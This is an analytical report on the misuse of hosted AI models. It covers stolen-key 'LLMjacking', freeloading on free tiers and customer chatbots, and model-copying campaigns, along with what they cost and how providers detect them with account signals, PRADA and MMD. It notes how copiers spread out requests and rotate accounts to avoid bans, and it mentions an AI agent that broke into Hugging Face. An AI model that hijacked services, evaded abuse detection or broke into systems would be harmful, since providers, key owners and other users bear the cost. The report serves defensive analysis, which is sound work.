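Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) records more than 85,000 requests that intruders sent to Bedrock, the Amazon service that hosts models from several developers. Of these, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts were for role-playing chats, many of them sexual. Other users seemed to want models that they couldn't buy where they lived, including a student in Russia who was working on a university project.

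Sysdig calculated that stolen access to Claude 2 could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day, and access to the newer Claude 3 Opus over $100,000. These figures are estimates of what an intruder could spend if nobody intervened. In a later announcement, Sysdig (2024) reported that one victim actually lost $30,000 in three hours. At that rate, a full day would have cost $240,000, so the daily estimates are plausible, at least for short bursts.

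Intruders have since worked faster. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which an intruder used a stolen cloud identity that at first had no access to AI models. The intruder obtained administrator rights, probably completed the form required for access, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,650 a second. The cloud service's automatic limits then stopped almost all further requests.

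Most of the requests appeared to come from a reseller's customers, because they varied in length and went to many models. The intruder also sent very short requests to one large model, apparently to check that the service was still working. Shivam (2026) points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike doesn't give the final bill. If all 200,000 requests had cost 3.2 cents each, like the programming exercises priced earlier, the total would have been $6,400. But many of the requests failed, and nobody outside the case knows how long the successful answers were.

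CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from cost harvesting, in which the attacker drives up the victim's bill to cause financial harm. It calls cost harvesting the most common technique in its "impact" category, which accounted for 8% of the AI-related techniques it observed over the year. Yet the one case it describes in detail looks like resale, where the victim's bill is a side effect. There is therefore little public evidence of attackers who want only to run up a bill, and an attacker who can sell the access has little reason to waste it.

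The best-documented resale case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in July 2024 that people were using customers' keys to generate prohibited images with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. It alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and then built software that let others generate images without their own key. Users made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft accuses the group of selling this access to people overseas.

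The complaint is detailed but gives little information about money. Microsoft puts its investigation and repair costs at "well over" $5,000, the minimum loss for a claim under US computer fraud law, and says the services taken were also worth more than $5,000. These statements meet a legal test but don't give the total loss. The complaint also gives no figure for the customers' losses. Providers sometimes waive charges after a theft, and then bear the cost instead of the key's owner.

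The harm may go beyond the bill. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) notes that an intruder can exhaust the owner's quota, which stops the company's own applications from working. Intruders may also use the account to attack others. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and ransom demands, used one company's stolen key for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, June 2026) likewise reported that intruders were using stolen AI access to build automated hacking tools. These newer uses can connect an innocent company's account to a crime, in addition to costing it money as the role-playing chats of 2024 did.

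### Free trials and other companies' chatbots

Some operators get free computing without stealing a key by opening many accounts and collecting the limited free allowance that a provider gives each new user. If every new account came with $5 of credit, the network of 20,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found would have received $100,000 in credit.

People can also get free answers from a company's customer-service chatbot, often without logging in, while the company pays a provider for each answer. If the chatbot answers general questions, they can use it in place of a paid model. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based assistant to write computer code. They did this mostly as a joke, and a few such answers cost very little.

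Software can run up a website's AI bill on a large scale. In 2023, a free program called GPT4Free passed its users' questions to websites that paid for access to OpenAI's models, including You.com and Quora. The sites paid for the answers, although the people asking never visited them. OpenAI demanded that the developer take the program down.

In August 2023, an intruder gained access to Sourcegraph, which makes programming tools, with an administrator's access token that an engineer had published by mistake. The intruder raised the request limits on free accounts, and someone built an application that let people use Sourcegraph's AI models through those accounts. Sourcegraph noticed the surge in traffic, removed the intruder and temporarily lowered the limits for all free users, including those who had done nothing wrong. OWASP lists the incident among the references for its 2025 entry.

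Subscribers can also use up computing capacity without breaking in. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its paid plans, in addition to limits that reset every five hours. It said some subscribers were running its programming agent Claude Code around the clock, while a small number were sharing accounts or reselling access. One user on a $200-a-month plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It did not say how much of the load came from resale, and running an agent all day is heavy use of a flat-price plan rather than abuse. Abuse was therefore part of the reason for the new limits, but not necessarily the main one.

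### Whether copying campaigns strain capacity

In its February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that extraction attacks don't typically put average users at risk, because they "do not threaten the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services". The campaign it described sent just over 100,000 prompts. Companies have since reported much larger campaigns, so the claim about availability needs to be checked against those volumes.

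The highest published daily figure is Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude, or about 35 a second. In Epoch AI's example, a rack running Kimi K2.6 can theoretically process 100 requests of 8,000 tokens, each with a 1,000-token answer, in about a second. At that rate, Alibaba's peak would have taken roughly a third of one rack.

The true load was probably higher. Claude may need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6, Alibaba wanted long reasoning traces, and real racks fall short of their theoretical speed. If each exchange therefore took up 30 times as much capacity, the campaign would have occupied about ten racks, or some 750 chips. The largest providers have hundreds of thousands of chips, so Google's claim holds for them even at 30 times the volume Google had described.

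Even a large provider that is almost full would notice little. Ten racks out of 10,000 would add a tenth of a percentage point to its utilisation. In the simple one-machine queue, going from 95.0% to 95.1% utilisation lengthens the average time from 20 service times to 20.4. The main uncertainty is how evenly the requests arrived. A daily average of 35 a second can include bursts many times higher, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the campaigns delayed other customers.

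The outcome would be different for a small company that runs its own model. If it had one rack like the one in the example, running at half capacity, an extra 35 requests a second would raise utilisation to 85%. By the same formula, the average time would rise from 2 service times to nearly 7. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives the example of a competitor copying a specialised model for financial analysis. The owner of such a model may have far less spare capacity than Google, so a copying campaign could slow the service even if the campaign's operator only wanted the answers.

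A copying campaign that uses stolen keys can leave the keys' owners with large bills or exhausted quotas, even when the provider has ample capacity and its service runs normally. Google's reassurance to average users is therefore too broad where a campaign depends on stolen access. Anthropic doesn't say how many stolen keys the laboratories' resellers used or what the owners lost.

The stolen account in CrowdStrike's case sent requests almost 50 times as fast as Alibaba did on its busiest day, but only for two minutes. A short burst through one account can therefore threaten a service, and certainly the account's owner, more than a campaign that sends many more requests over weeks. Copiers have good reason to spread out their requests, because slowing the service would delay their own collection and draw attention to them.

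### Limits and their side effects

OWASP recommends limits on input size and the number of requests, timeouts for long operations, and caps on the number of queued tasks. It also advises companies to design services so that some functions keep running under heavy load. Each of these measures can also stop legitimate work.

Limits on the number of requests are simple, but they ignore how much computation each request uses. An account with 500 requests a day would use 750,000 output tokens if each answer took 1,500. With the long puzzles in *ReasoningBomb*, the same 500 requests would produce 9.4 million. A daily quota of 750,000 tokens would stop the puzzles after 40 requests. It would also stop a mathematician after 40 hard questions that needed equally long reasoning, because a token quota doesn't distinguish worthwhile requests from wasteful ones.

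Token quotas are also hard to enforce because the server can't know an answer's length in advance. If it reserves enough tokens for the longest permitted answer when a request arrives, it blocks customers who would have needed much less. Counting tokens as it produces them avoids this, but many requests sent at once may then exceed the quota before the server has counted their tokens.

An output cap limits the damage from any one request. With a 100-token prompt and a 32,000-token cap, the output can be at most 320 times as long as the input. But the simulation by Liu, Wang and colleagues used a 32,000-token cap, and the hostile requests still took most of the computing time. Lowering the cap to 8,000 tokens would help more, but it would also cut off some legitimate answers, sometimes before any visible text appears.

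Spending limits protect the owner of a key from an unlimited bill, but they can turn a financial attack into an outage. Suppose a small company sets a limit of $1,000 a month and each request costs 3.2 cents. About 31,000 requests would use up the limit, which would take 19 seconds at the rate in the CrowdStrike case. The company's own application would then stop working until someone raised the limit. Setting the limit over a shorter period, such as $35 a day, would reduce the loss from a month's service to a day's, but real customers could also reach that limit on a busy day.

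The limit also has to stop requests, not just report them. On large cloud platforms, a budget often only triggers a warning, and the customer has to set up an automatic cut-off separately. A warning that arrives an hour later is little use against a two-minute burst. Giving each application its own key and limit helps contain a theft, because the other keys still work after an intruder exhausts one key's limit.

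Queue priority protects chosen customers without rejecting anyone. In the earlier example of a single machine at 95% utilisation, established customers might account for 80 percentage points of the load and new or free accounts for the other 15. If the machine always serves established customers first, interrupting other work to do so, their average time falls from 20 service times to 5, as if the additional traffic did not exist. The average for everyone else rises to 100 service times.

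Delaying lower-priority traffic is acceptable if all of it is hostile. If it includes students on free plans or a new company's first customers, they bear the entire delay. Priority also fails when hostile requests come from a stolen key, because the thief gets the owner's place in the queue.

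## What a campaign costs each side

The same million requests can make or lose money for a provider, depending on how the sender gets access. The sender's costs vary just as widely. No accused company has published what it spent, and no provider has published what it lost, so any estimate has to combine published prices with assumptions.

### The bill at list price

An operator who wants M usable training examples pays about

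C = M(a·p₁ + b·p₂)/k,

where a and b are the input and output tokens in an average exchange, p₁ and p₂ are the prices per input and output token, and k is the share of answers worth keeping. For a campaign that has already sent N exchanges, the bill is N(a·p₁ + b·p₂), however good or bad the answers were, and it has bought kN examples.

Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign. Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects, which would make a total of 130 to 325 billion tokens. The cost depends heavily on how many are output tokens, which Lambert doesn't specify. In Anthropic's worked example of a coding session, 77% of the tokens are input, so 80% input is a reasonable assumption for a campaign aimed at coding.

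At Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, an exchange of 10,000 tokens then costs 7.2 cents and one of 25,000 costs 18 cents. The whole campaign would cost between $936,000 and $2.34 million, or twice as much on Claude Fable 5.2. If Lambert's figure covers only output, the range on Opus 5.5 is $2.6 million to $6.5 million. MiniMax used older models at the prices of the time, so these figures estimate what such a campaign would cost now.

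If half the answers are worth keeping, a useful example costs 14 to 36 cents. If a programming session takes 100 exchanges and half the sessions end in working code, each successful session costs $14 to $36.

### Cheaper ways to pay

Programming sessions suit caching because each request repeats most of the previous one. In Anthropic's example, 80% of the input comes from the cache. On the cheapest setting, storing new text in the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. Reading it back costs a twentieth of the input price on Opus 5.5. Caching at these rates cuts the campaign's bill by about a third.

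Batch mode halves the bill, and Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts. However, a programming agent can't choose its next step until it has the previous answer, so a session of 100 steps would wait for 100 batches. The combined discount is more realistic for separate exercises that begin with the same instructions.

| How the operator pays | 10,000 tokens per exchange | 25,000 tokens per exchange |
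|---|---|---|
| List price | $936,000 | $2.34 million |
| List price, 80% of input from cache | $641,000 | $1.60 million |
| Batch mode | $468,000 | $1.17 million |
| Batch mode and cache | $320,000 | $801,000 |
| Reseller at half price | $468,000 | $1.17 million |
| Flat-rate plans used at ten times their price | $94,000 | $234,000 |

*Estimated cost of 13 million exchanges with Claude Opus 5.5, with 80% of tokens as input.*

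Flat-rate plans offer a larger saving. A provider can sell a generous allowance for a fixed price because most subscribers leave much of it unused. A team that shares one account, or a program that runs day and night, uses all of it. The operator pays the list-price bill divided by r, where r is the list price of the tokens an account uses divided by its subscription fee. The subscriber who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan in 2025 reached a ratio of at least 100. Anthropic's weekly limits have presumably lowered the maximum since then, so the table assumes a ratio of 10. At that ratio, each $200 plan yields $2,000 of tokens a month, and the campaign needs 468 to 1,170 monthly subscriptions. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise providers to watch the ratio of usage to subscription.

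*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of resellers that relay requests to AI models, included one that charged half the official price. Of nine resellers added in a later round, four charged less than the official price and five charged about the same. The researchers selected resellers by price group, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common discounts are. A reseller can charge less than the official price only if it gets access more cheaply itself, has other income, such as from selling saved conversations, or secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Substitution would hurt a customer trying to copy a model, who would be training on the wrong model's answers.

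Some access to models costs nothing. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an API, 93% of them created in 2026. One turns the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a programming assistant. Of the 1,588 routes to a model that the paper traces, 304 could choose or switch between accounts and so combine their free allowances. Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 prohibit at least one of the practices involved. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chat services are among the most common sources, along with Google's and OpenAI's, so companies accused of copying also have their free computing used up this way.

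When an operator uses stolen keys or cards, someone else pays for the tokens. The operator pays only the reseller's fee and has to replace banned accounts.

### What the alternatives cost

An operator could pay people to write the examples instead. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, or about $50 to $100 an hour for 2,000 hours of work. If one of them needs 15 minutes to write a programming solution, that solution costs $12.50 to $25, compared with 14 cents for each example in the earlier exercise set. Even at $10 an hour, a person would cost about 18 times as much as the model.

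The gap is smaller for long sessions but still wide. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges made up 130,000 sessions, and each would take a person four hours, paying people for the same work would cost $26 million to $52 million at the researchers' rates. However, people can provide knowledge that the teacher model lacks and that requests therefore can't extract.

Training on the answers is cheap by comparison. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, gives a training requirement of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, one pass over MiniMax's 130 to 325 billion tokens would cost $47,000 to $117,000, a twentieth of the list-price bill. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures a copier's budget only in requests and distinct prompts, and treats all filtering and training on the copier's own machines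 as free. This is a fair simplification for a single pass, but it leaves out the experiments needed to find out which answers help. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs.

Dollar prices also understate what the answers are worth to a company that has the money for more chips but can't get them. Lambert argues that such a company can use another company's API as a substitute for GPUs. Getting access to a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and the company pays only for what it uses.

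The teacher's development costs are far larger than the campaign's, though the two are hard to compare. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a leaked financial statement shows that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. The campaign's list-price bill is less than 0.01% of that, but the $34 billion also covers serving customers, and no copier obtains everything OpenAI built. A closer comparison is a single training run, such as that of the largest Llama 3.1 model, for which Meta reported about 31 million GPU-hours, or $62 million at $2 an hour. The campaign would cost 1.5% to 4% of that. This fits Anthropic's statement that competitors can acquire capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them, as long as the copier already has a strong base model, which is a separate expense.

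### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. When R1 followed a month later, many people took that figure as the cost of matching OpenAI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives R1's reported training cost as roughly $6 million. DeepSeek later put R1's additional training at $294,000, so by its method of counting, V3 and R1 together cost about that much.

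The V3 report says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and prices GPUs as if DeepSeek had rented them. Epoch AI says that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated for reasons like these. It still estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's o1, though it calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

The US agencies raise a different objection, that the $5.6 million is misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. If that means what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is probably modest. A campaign as large as MiniMax's would have added 17% to 42% to the $5.6 million at the list prices used above, and less through subscriptions or stolen accounts. If it means what American companies spent creating the abilities that DeepSeek copied, the sum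 could be enormous, but DeepSeek did not bear that expense.

The dates also weaken the agencies' argument. Of the twelve American models they list for R1 and V3, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly the one they call GPT-4 Mini were on sale when DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure. The others could have contributed only to later updates.

DeepSeek denies deliberately training V3 on OpenAI's answers. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it said the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. Either way, the $5.6 million is a poor measure of DeepSeek's total spending, because it leaves out experiments, staff and chips.

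### What the provider gains or loses

The provider's result from a campaign is

Π = R − C − F − S,

where R is the money it receives and keeps, C the cost of the computing capacity, F its losses from fraud, and S the profit it later loses to a rival that the campaign has strengthened.

Companies don't publish what it costs them to answer a request. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents of spending per dollar of revenue. That spending covers more than serving customers, so the average cost of answering requests should be lower. On these figures, a campaign that paid $936,000 at list price would cost the provider up to $544,000 in computing and leave it at least $392,000 ahead, before counting any effect on future sales.

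PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) points out that the cost of one more request also depends on how full the machines are. An additional request costs the provider little when there is room in the batch, but when the machines are full, the provider has to turn away someone else or find more capacity.

More capacity can be expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in one quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the next, when it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity. Assuming that capacity cost twice as much per chip as the rest, each additional dollar of revenue took about 87 cents of computing, so Anthropic would still have made a small profit on a copier who paid list price.

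The table applies these figures to the smaller version of the MiniMax-sized campaign. The last column is for the case where every request displaces one from a customer who would have paid list price.

| How the operator gets access | Provider receives | Result at average computing cost | Result if it displaces other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $936,000 | +$392,000 | $0 |
| Batch mode | $468,000 | −$76,000 | −$468,000 |
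| Flat-rate plans used at ten times their price | $94,000 | −$451,000 | −$842,000 |
| Free trials or stolen cards | $0 | −$544,000 | −$936,000 |

*Estimates before fraud costs and lost future sales.*

The loss in batch mode is probably not real, because providers can run batches on machines that would otherwise be idle. The losses on flat-rate plans and free access are more likely to be real. At a serving cost of 58 cents per dollar of list price, a provider loses money on a subscriber who uses tokens with a list price of more than 1.72 times the subscription fee, or $344 on a $200 plan. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic earns most of its revenue from per-token charges and less from subscriptions, so most of its income is not exposed to this kind of loss.

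When an operator pays with a stolen card, the provider can lose more than the cost of the unpaid tokens. After the cardholder disputes the charge, the provider has to return the money and usually pay the bank a fee. If the fee is $15 and an operator uses 5,000 stolen cards, the fees add $75,000 to the provider's losses. When an operator uses a stolen API key, the provider receives the list price if the key's owner pays, and nothing if the provider waives the charge.

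Anthropic has published the number of exchanges but not what the accounts paid, so outsiders don't know which row best describes a real campaign. It also reports fraudulent accounts and stolen cards, which suggests that it lost money on at least part of the traffic from the start.

### Sales lost to a cheaper rival

Lost future sales can matter more to the provider than all of a campaign's other costs and income. If copying cost Anthropic $936,000 to $2.34 million in revenue at its usual margin, that would wipe out the profit on a list-price campaign. Anthropic took in that much about every seven to 18 minutes in the third quarter. If a stronger rival forced it to cut prices by 1%, it would lose about $170 million a quarter. A provider therefore has good reason to forbid copying even by customers who pay in full.

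It is unknown whether copying has cost any provider sales on this scale. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens, but it was also competing with OpenAI and Google. Its growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) does not mention copies and instead points to unpopular Claude models, a strong OpenAI model, Fable's data-retention rules and perhaps the season to explain the slowdown.

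Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives a reason to expect providers to lose few sales to copied models for now. Demand for the best models exceeds what the available chips can serve, which keeps prices high and lets a provider replace any customer who leaves. During this shortage, a campaign therefore tends to hurt a provider more by taking capacity that others would pay for than by helping a rival win sales. Competition from the copy matters more once chips are plentiful, when the campaign's computing costs the provider little.

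Copying also makes a model cheaper to develop, but not cheaper to run. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's Sol. Stratechery doubts that Kimi costs less to serve, and notes that it reportedly needs significantly more tokens for the same task. The copier's lasting advantage is that it has less development spending to recover, so it can survive at prices at which the original developer would lose money.

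### Making useful answers expensive

A provider doesn't have to stop every request to defeat a campaign. It only has to make each useful example cost more than the copier's next best source. With the cost of accounts included, a useful example costs

(t + A/n)/k,

where t is the token cost of an exchange, A the price of a new account, and n the number of exchanges it carries before the provider bans it. A provider can raise t by ending subsidies, raise A through stricter identity checks, lower n by detecting accounts sooner, or lower k by making answers less useful for training. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers in order to reduce the campaigns' payoff.

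Suppose an account costs $20 and is used for 670 exchanges, the average in Anthropic's February disclosure, and the copier keeps half the answers. The copier could instead use Kimi K3 at its original token prices, but that model solves only 5% of the difficult problems the copier cares about. These figures are illustrative, except for the token prices and the 670 exchanges.

| Situation | Cost per exchange | Share kept | Cost per useful example |
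|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts last 670 exchanges | 10 cents | 50% | $0.20 |
| Accounts last 50 exchanges | 47 cents | 50% | $0.94 |
| Accounts last 50 exchanges, answers altered | 47 cents | 25% | $1.89 |
| Kimi K3 instead | 5 cents | 5% | $1.08 |

*For exchanges of 10,000 tokens, with 80% as input.*

Faster bans raise the copier's cost almost fivefold, even though it can replace every account, but in this example the campaign becomes uneconomic only when the answers also lose value. The comparison depends on the task. On problems that Kimi K3 solves half the time, each useful answer from it costs about 11 cents, so the copier has no financial reason to use Claude. As open models improve, a defence therefore doesn't have to raise the copier's costs as far to make using Claude uneconomic.

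Some proposed defences aim to raise the copier's costs. *Caliber* (2026), designed for services that return numerical scores, tries to increase the number of queries a copier needs. *Let Them Steal* (2026) sets a trap of prepared material for copiers. It argues that the provider builds the trap once, while the number of queries a copier wastes on it grows with the copier's budget. This calculation leaves out the computing needed to answer the wasted queries, which the provider pays for if the copier uses free or stolen accounts.

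Higher costs may also reduce a campaign without ending it. An operator would probably give up the easiest tasks first and keep the few that no other model can do. A company short of chips might pay far more than the alternatives seem to justify, and one with government support might not need to make a profit. The calculation should also include the costs of a defence to legitimate customers.

### Whether copying weakens the incentive to invest

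Just Security argues that American laboratories spend billions on training and recover the money through subscriptions and API fees, which works only while their best capabilities are hard to get elsewhere. It calls copying those capabilities and giving the results away "a large-scale subsidy of the global AI market at U.S. developers' expense", and says the companies that do this face almost no legal or commercial consequences.

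Whether a new model is profitable to develop depends on how long the developer stays ahead. If the model costs F to develop and earns an additional π a month for the L months before rivals match it, the developer profits when πL is greater than F. Suppose F is $3 billion and π is $1 billion. If copying shortened the lead from five months to two, it would turn a $2 billion profit into a $1 billion loss. In practice, the additional profit doesn't drop to zero when a rival catches up. Stratechery observes that customers tend to stay with the programming tool they started with, and that leading developers have had months to reduce the cost of serving a model by the time others match it.

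The threat of copying has not stopped investors from financing frontier models so far, though they might have invested even more without it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, and Rijo reports that its commitments to buy computing have reached $895.4 billion. Investors had known about the campaigns since February from Anthropic's disclosures.

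Users have gained from cheaper models made by companies that follow the leading developers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, was the base for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Sequoia invests in companies that buy access to models, so it has an interest in low prices, but the adoption is real. Stratechery describes a benefit unrelated to price. After an AI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, safeguards on American models prevented the platform's security team from using them to investigate, so the team ran Zhipu's open GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Alibaba and Zhipu also do their own research, so not all of this benefit comes from copying.

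Stratechery proposes that the United States explicitly allow AI companies to train on collected data and, in return, ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. It argues that the laboratories built their models from other people's work on the internet, and that American developers who obey the terms now learn from Chinese models instead. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Chinese models to prepare its own for reinforcement learning. Copiers could then pay list price openly, which would remove the fraud losses and the subsidy but not the loss of future sales.

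Providers might respond by raising prices or withholding their best models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies a related choice in a two-period model where a developer sets its price and openness before a competitor enters. It concludes that policymakers should expect developers to adjust both in response to new rules, though it doesn't deal with distillation. Lambert thinks no leading laboratory will give up its API soon, but he notes that a company could restrict its latest models to its own products if it considered distillation an extreme risk.

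The case for protecting developers is strongest where a copy arrives quickly and takes sales before the developer has recovered the original's costs. Open models are two to three months behind by Raschka's measure, and customers are still competing for scarce computing capacity, so the present evidence favours Stratechery's view that leading developers can tolerate competitors that follow them. A much shorter lag or an end to the chip shortage could change that. If developers then cut back, users would lose too, because companies that learn from leading models depend on others to keep building them.

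## Detecting a campaign in the traffic

A provider can raise a copier's costs by banning its accounts sooner, but it first has to distinguish them from ordinary customers' accounts, and a single request is seldom enough to do that.

### What a thousand requests add

In Anthropic's approximate example of a prompt that copiers sent repeatedly, the sender tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data and backed by complete reasoning. A consultancy could send the same prompt every day for ordinary work.

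Suppose prompts of this kind make up 2% of requests from ordinary accounts and 4% of requests from copiers' accounts, and one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier. One such prompt raises the probability that its sender is a copier from 0.1% to 0.2%. An ordinary account should send about 20 of these prompts in 1,000 requests, give or take four or five. If an account sends 40 in 1,000, the probability that it belongs to a copier is 74%. Each matching prompt doubles the odds and each of the other 960 requests lowers them by about 2%, so the 1,000 requests together multiply the odds by about 2,800.

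This calculation treats every ordinary account as a random sample of ordinary traffic, but real accounts are not random samples. A data analyst, for example, may send only this kind of prompt. A thousand requests can therefore show very clearly that an account is unusual without showing that its owner is copying the model.

### Signals from accounts

Providers can also look at how an account behaves. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching the ratio of usage to subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and throughput on the scale of a large company. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists further signals from the same advisory, including accounts that never go idle, though each of these signals can have an innocent cause.

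| Signal | Reported by | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Usage far above what the subscription normally covers | NSA, CISA and FBI | A developer runs a programming agent all day |
| New account at maximum usage immediately | NSA, CISA and FBI | A company moves a finished product from another provider |
| Company-scale throughput | NSA, CISA and FBI | A small firm runs a large batch job |
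| One account used from many network addresses and programs | Paganini | Colleagues share an account |
| No idle periods | Paganini | An application has users in every time zone |
| Several accounts with one payment method | Anthropic | An employer pays for several teams |
| Near-identical prompts on a narrow subject | Anthropic | An application puts its users' text into a template |

Paganini notes that any one of these signals might mean nothing, and that the agencies are relying on the combination. But the signals are not independent. A firm that starts a large batch job on a new account will show maximum usage, high throughput and no idle periods all at once. If 2% of honest accounts belong to such firms, the combination will flag at least one honest account in 50. If the three signals were independent and each appeared in 5% of honest accounts, it would flag only one in 8,000.

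Signals based on volume also miss the slower campaigns, such as Moonshot's forwarding of its customers' requests at about six per account per day.

Anthropic therefore uses metadata to find the accounts in a reseller network, then tries to identify the organisation behind their activity. If it succeeds, it can act against everything the organisation controls instead of banning accounts one at a time. Even this may fail if the operator has other accounts in reserve, as Alibaba did.

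Grouping accounts also gives the provider more evidence. A single Moonshot forwarding account sent too few requests to reveal much, but together the accounts sent about 30,000 a day. However, a network can carry many people's traffic. Anthropic describes one account that was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Evidence against one customer of such a relay is weak evidence against the others, although all of them may be breaking Anthropic's rules on access.

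Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs trained to recognise requests typical of copying, including those meant to make a model reveal its reasoning. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It hasn't published how many campaigns the classifiers miss or how many honest customers they flag. Academic detectors are simpler, but their error rates are public.

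### Distances between successive queries

*PRADA* (2018), an early detector by Mika Juuti and colleagues, protected small models that classify images from being copied. The copying methods of the time started with a few real images and made many more by altering them in controlled steps. Each altered image looked harmless, but the distances between images were unnaturally regular.

For each new image, PRADA finds the closest earlier image from the same client that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between them. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and checks whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic,

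W = (Σᵢ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are constants based on where the ordered values of a normal sample would be expected to fall. W is close to 1 if the distances fit the bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold that the provider chooses.

With a threshold of 0.96 on a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they stopped sending the real images that made up their first 100 queries. A third attack took 5,560 queries to detect, but its first 5,000 were random images.

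A model for traffic signs was harder to protect. With a threshold of 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. At 0.94, it caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. The 0.1% figure excludes cars that photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. Their photographs are so similar that the higher threshold produced many false alarms. A programming agent's repetitive requests might also cause false alarms.

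The researchers counted false alarms per 50 queries, so their rate is lower than a busy customer's chance of having at least one. A customer that sends 6,000 queries sends 120 groups of 50. At a rate of 0.1% per group, that customer has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if the groups are independent, or less if false alarms tend to occur together.

PRADA works less well when a copier uses natural data. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated an attack that queried the digit model with pictures of clothing, and found PRADA unsuited to detecting this kind of copying. PRADA also performs poorly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to written queries, and it flagged 51.6% of the honest streams and only 49.0% of the hostile ones.

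### Comparing a window with ordinary traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector takes a window of traffic, usually 1,500 queries, and tests whether the whole set differs from ordinary traffic, regardless of the order of the queries. A window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the entire service.

A small language model first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A function k(x, y), called a kernel, then scores how close two embeddings are, from nearly 0 for distant ones to 1 for identical ones. For a set X of m embeddings and a set Y of n, the detector calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

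MMD²(X, Y) = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(mn).

The first two sums run over all pairs of different queries within a set, and the last over all pairs with one query from each set. The formula adds the average similarity within X to the average similarity within Y, then subtracts twice the average similarity between queries in X and queries in Y.

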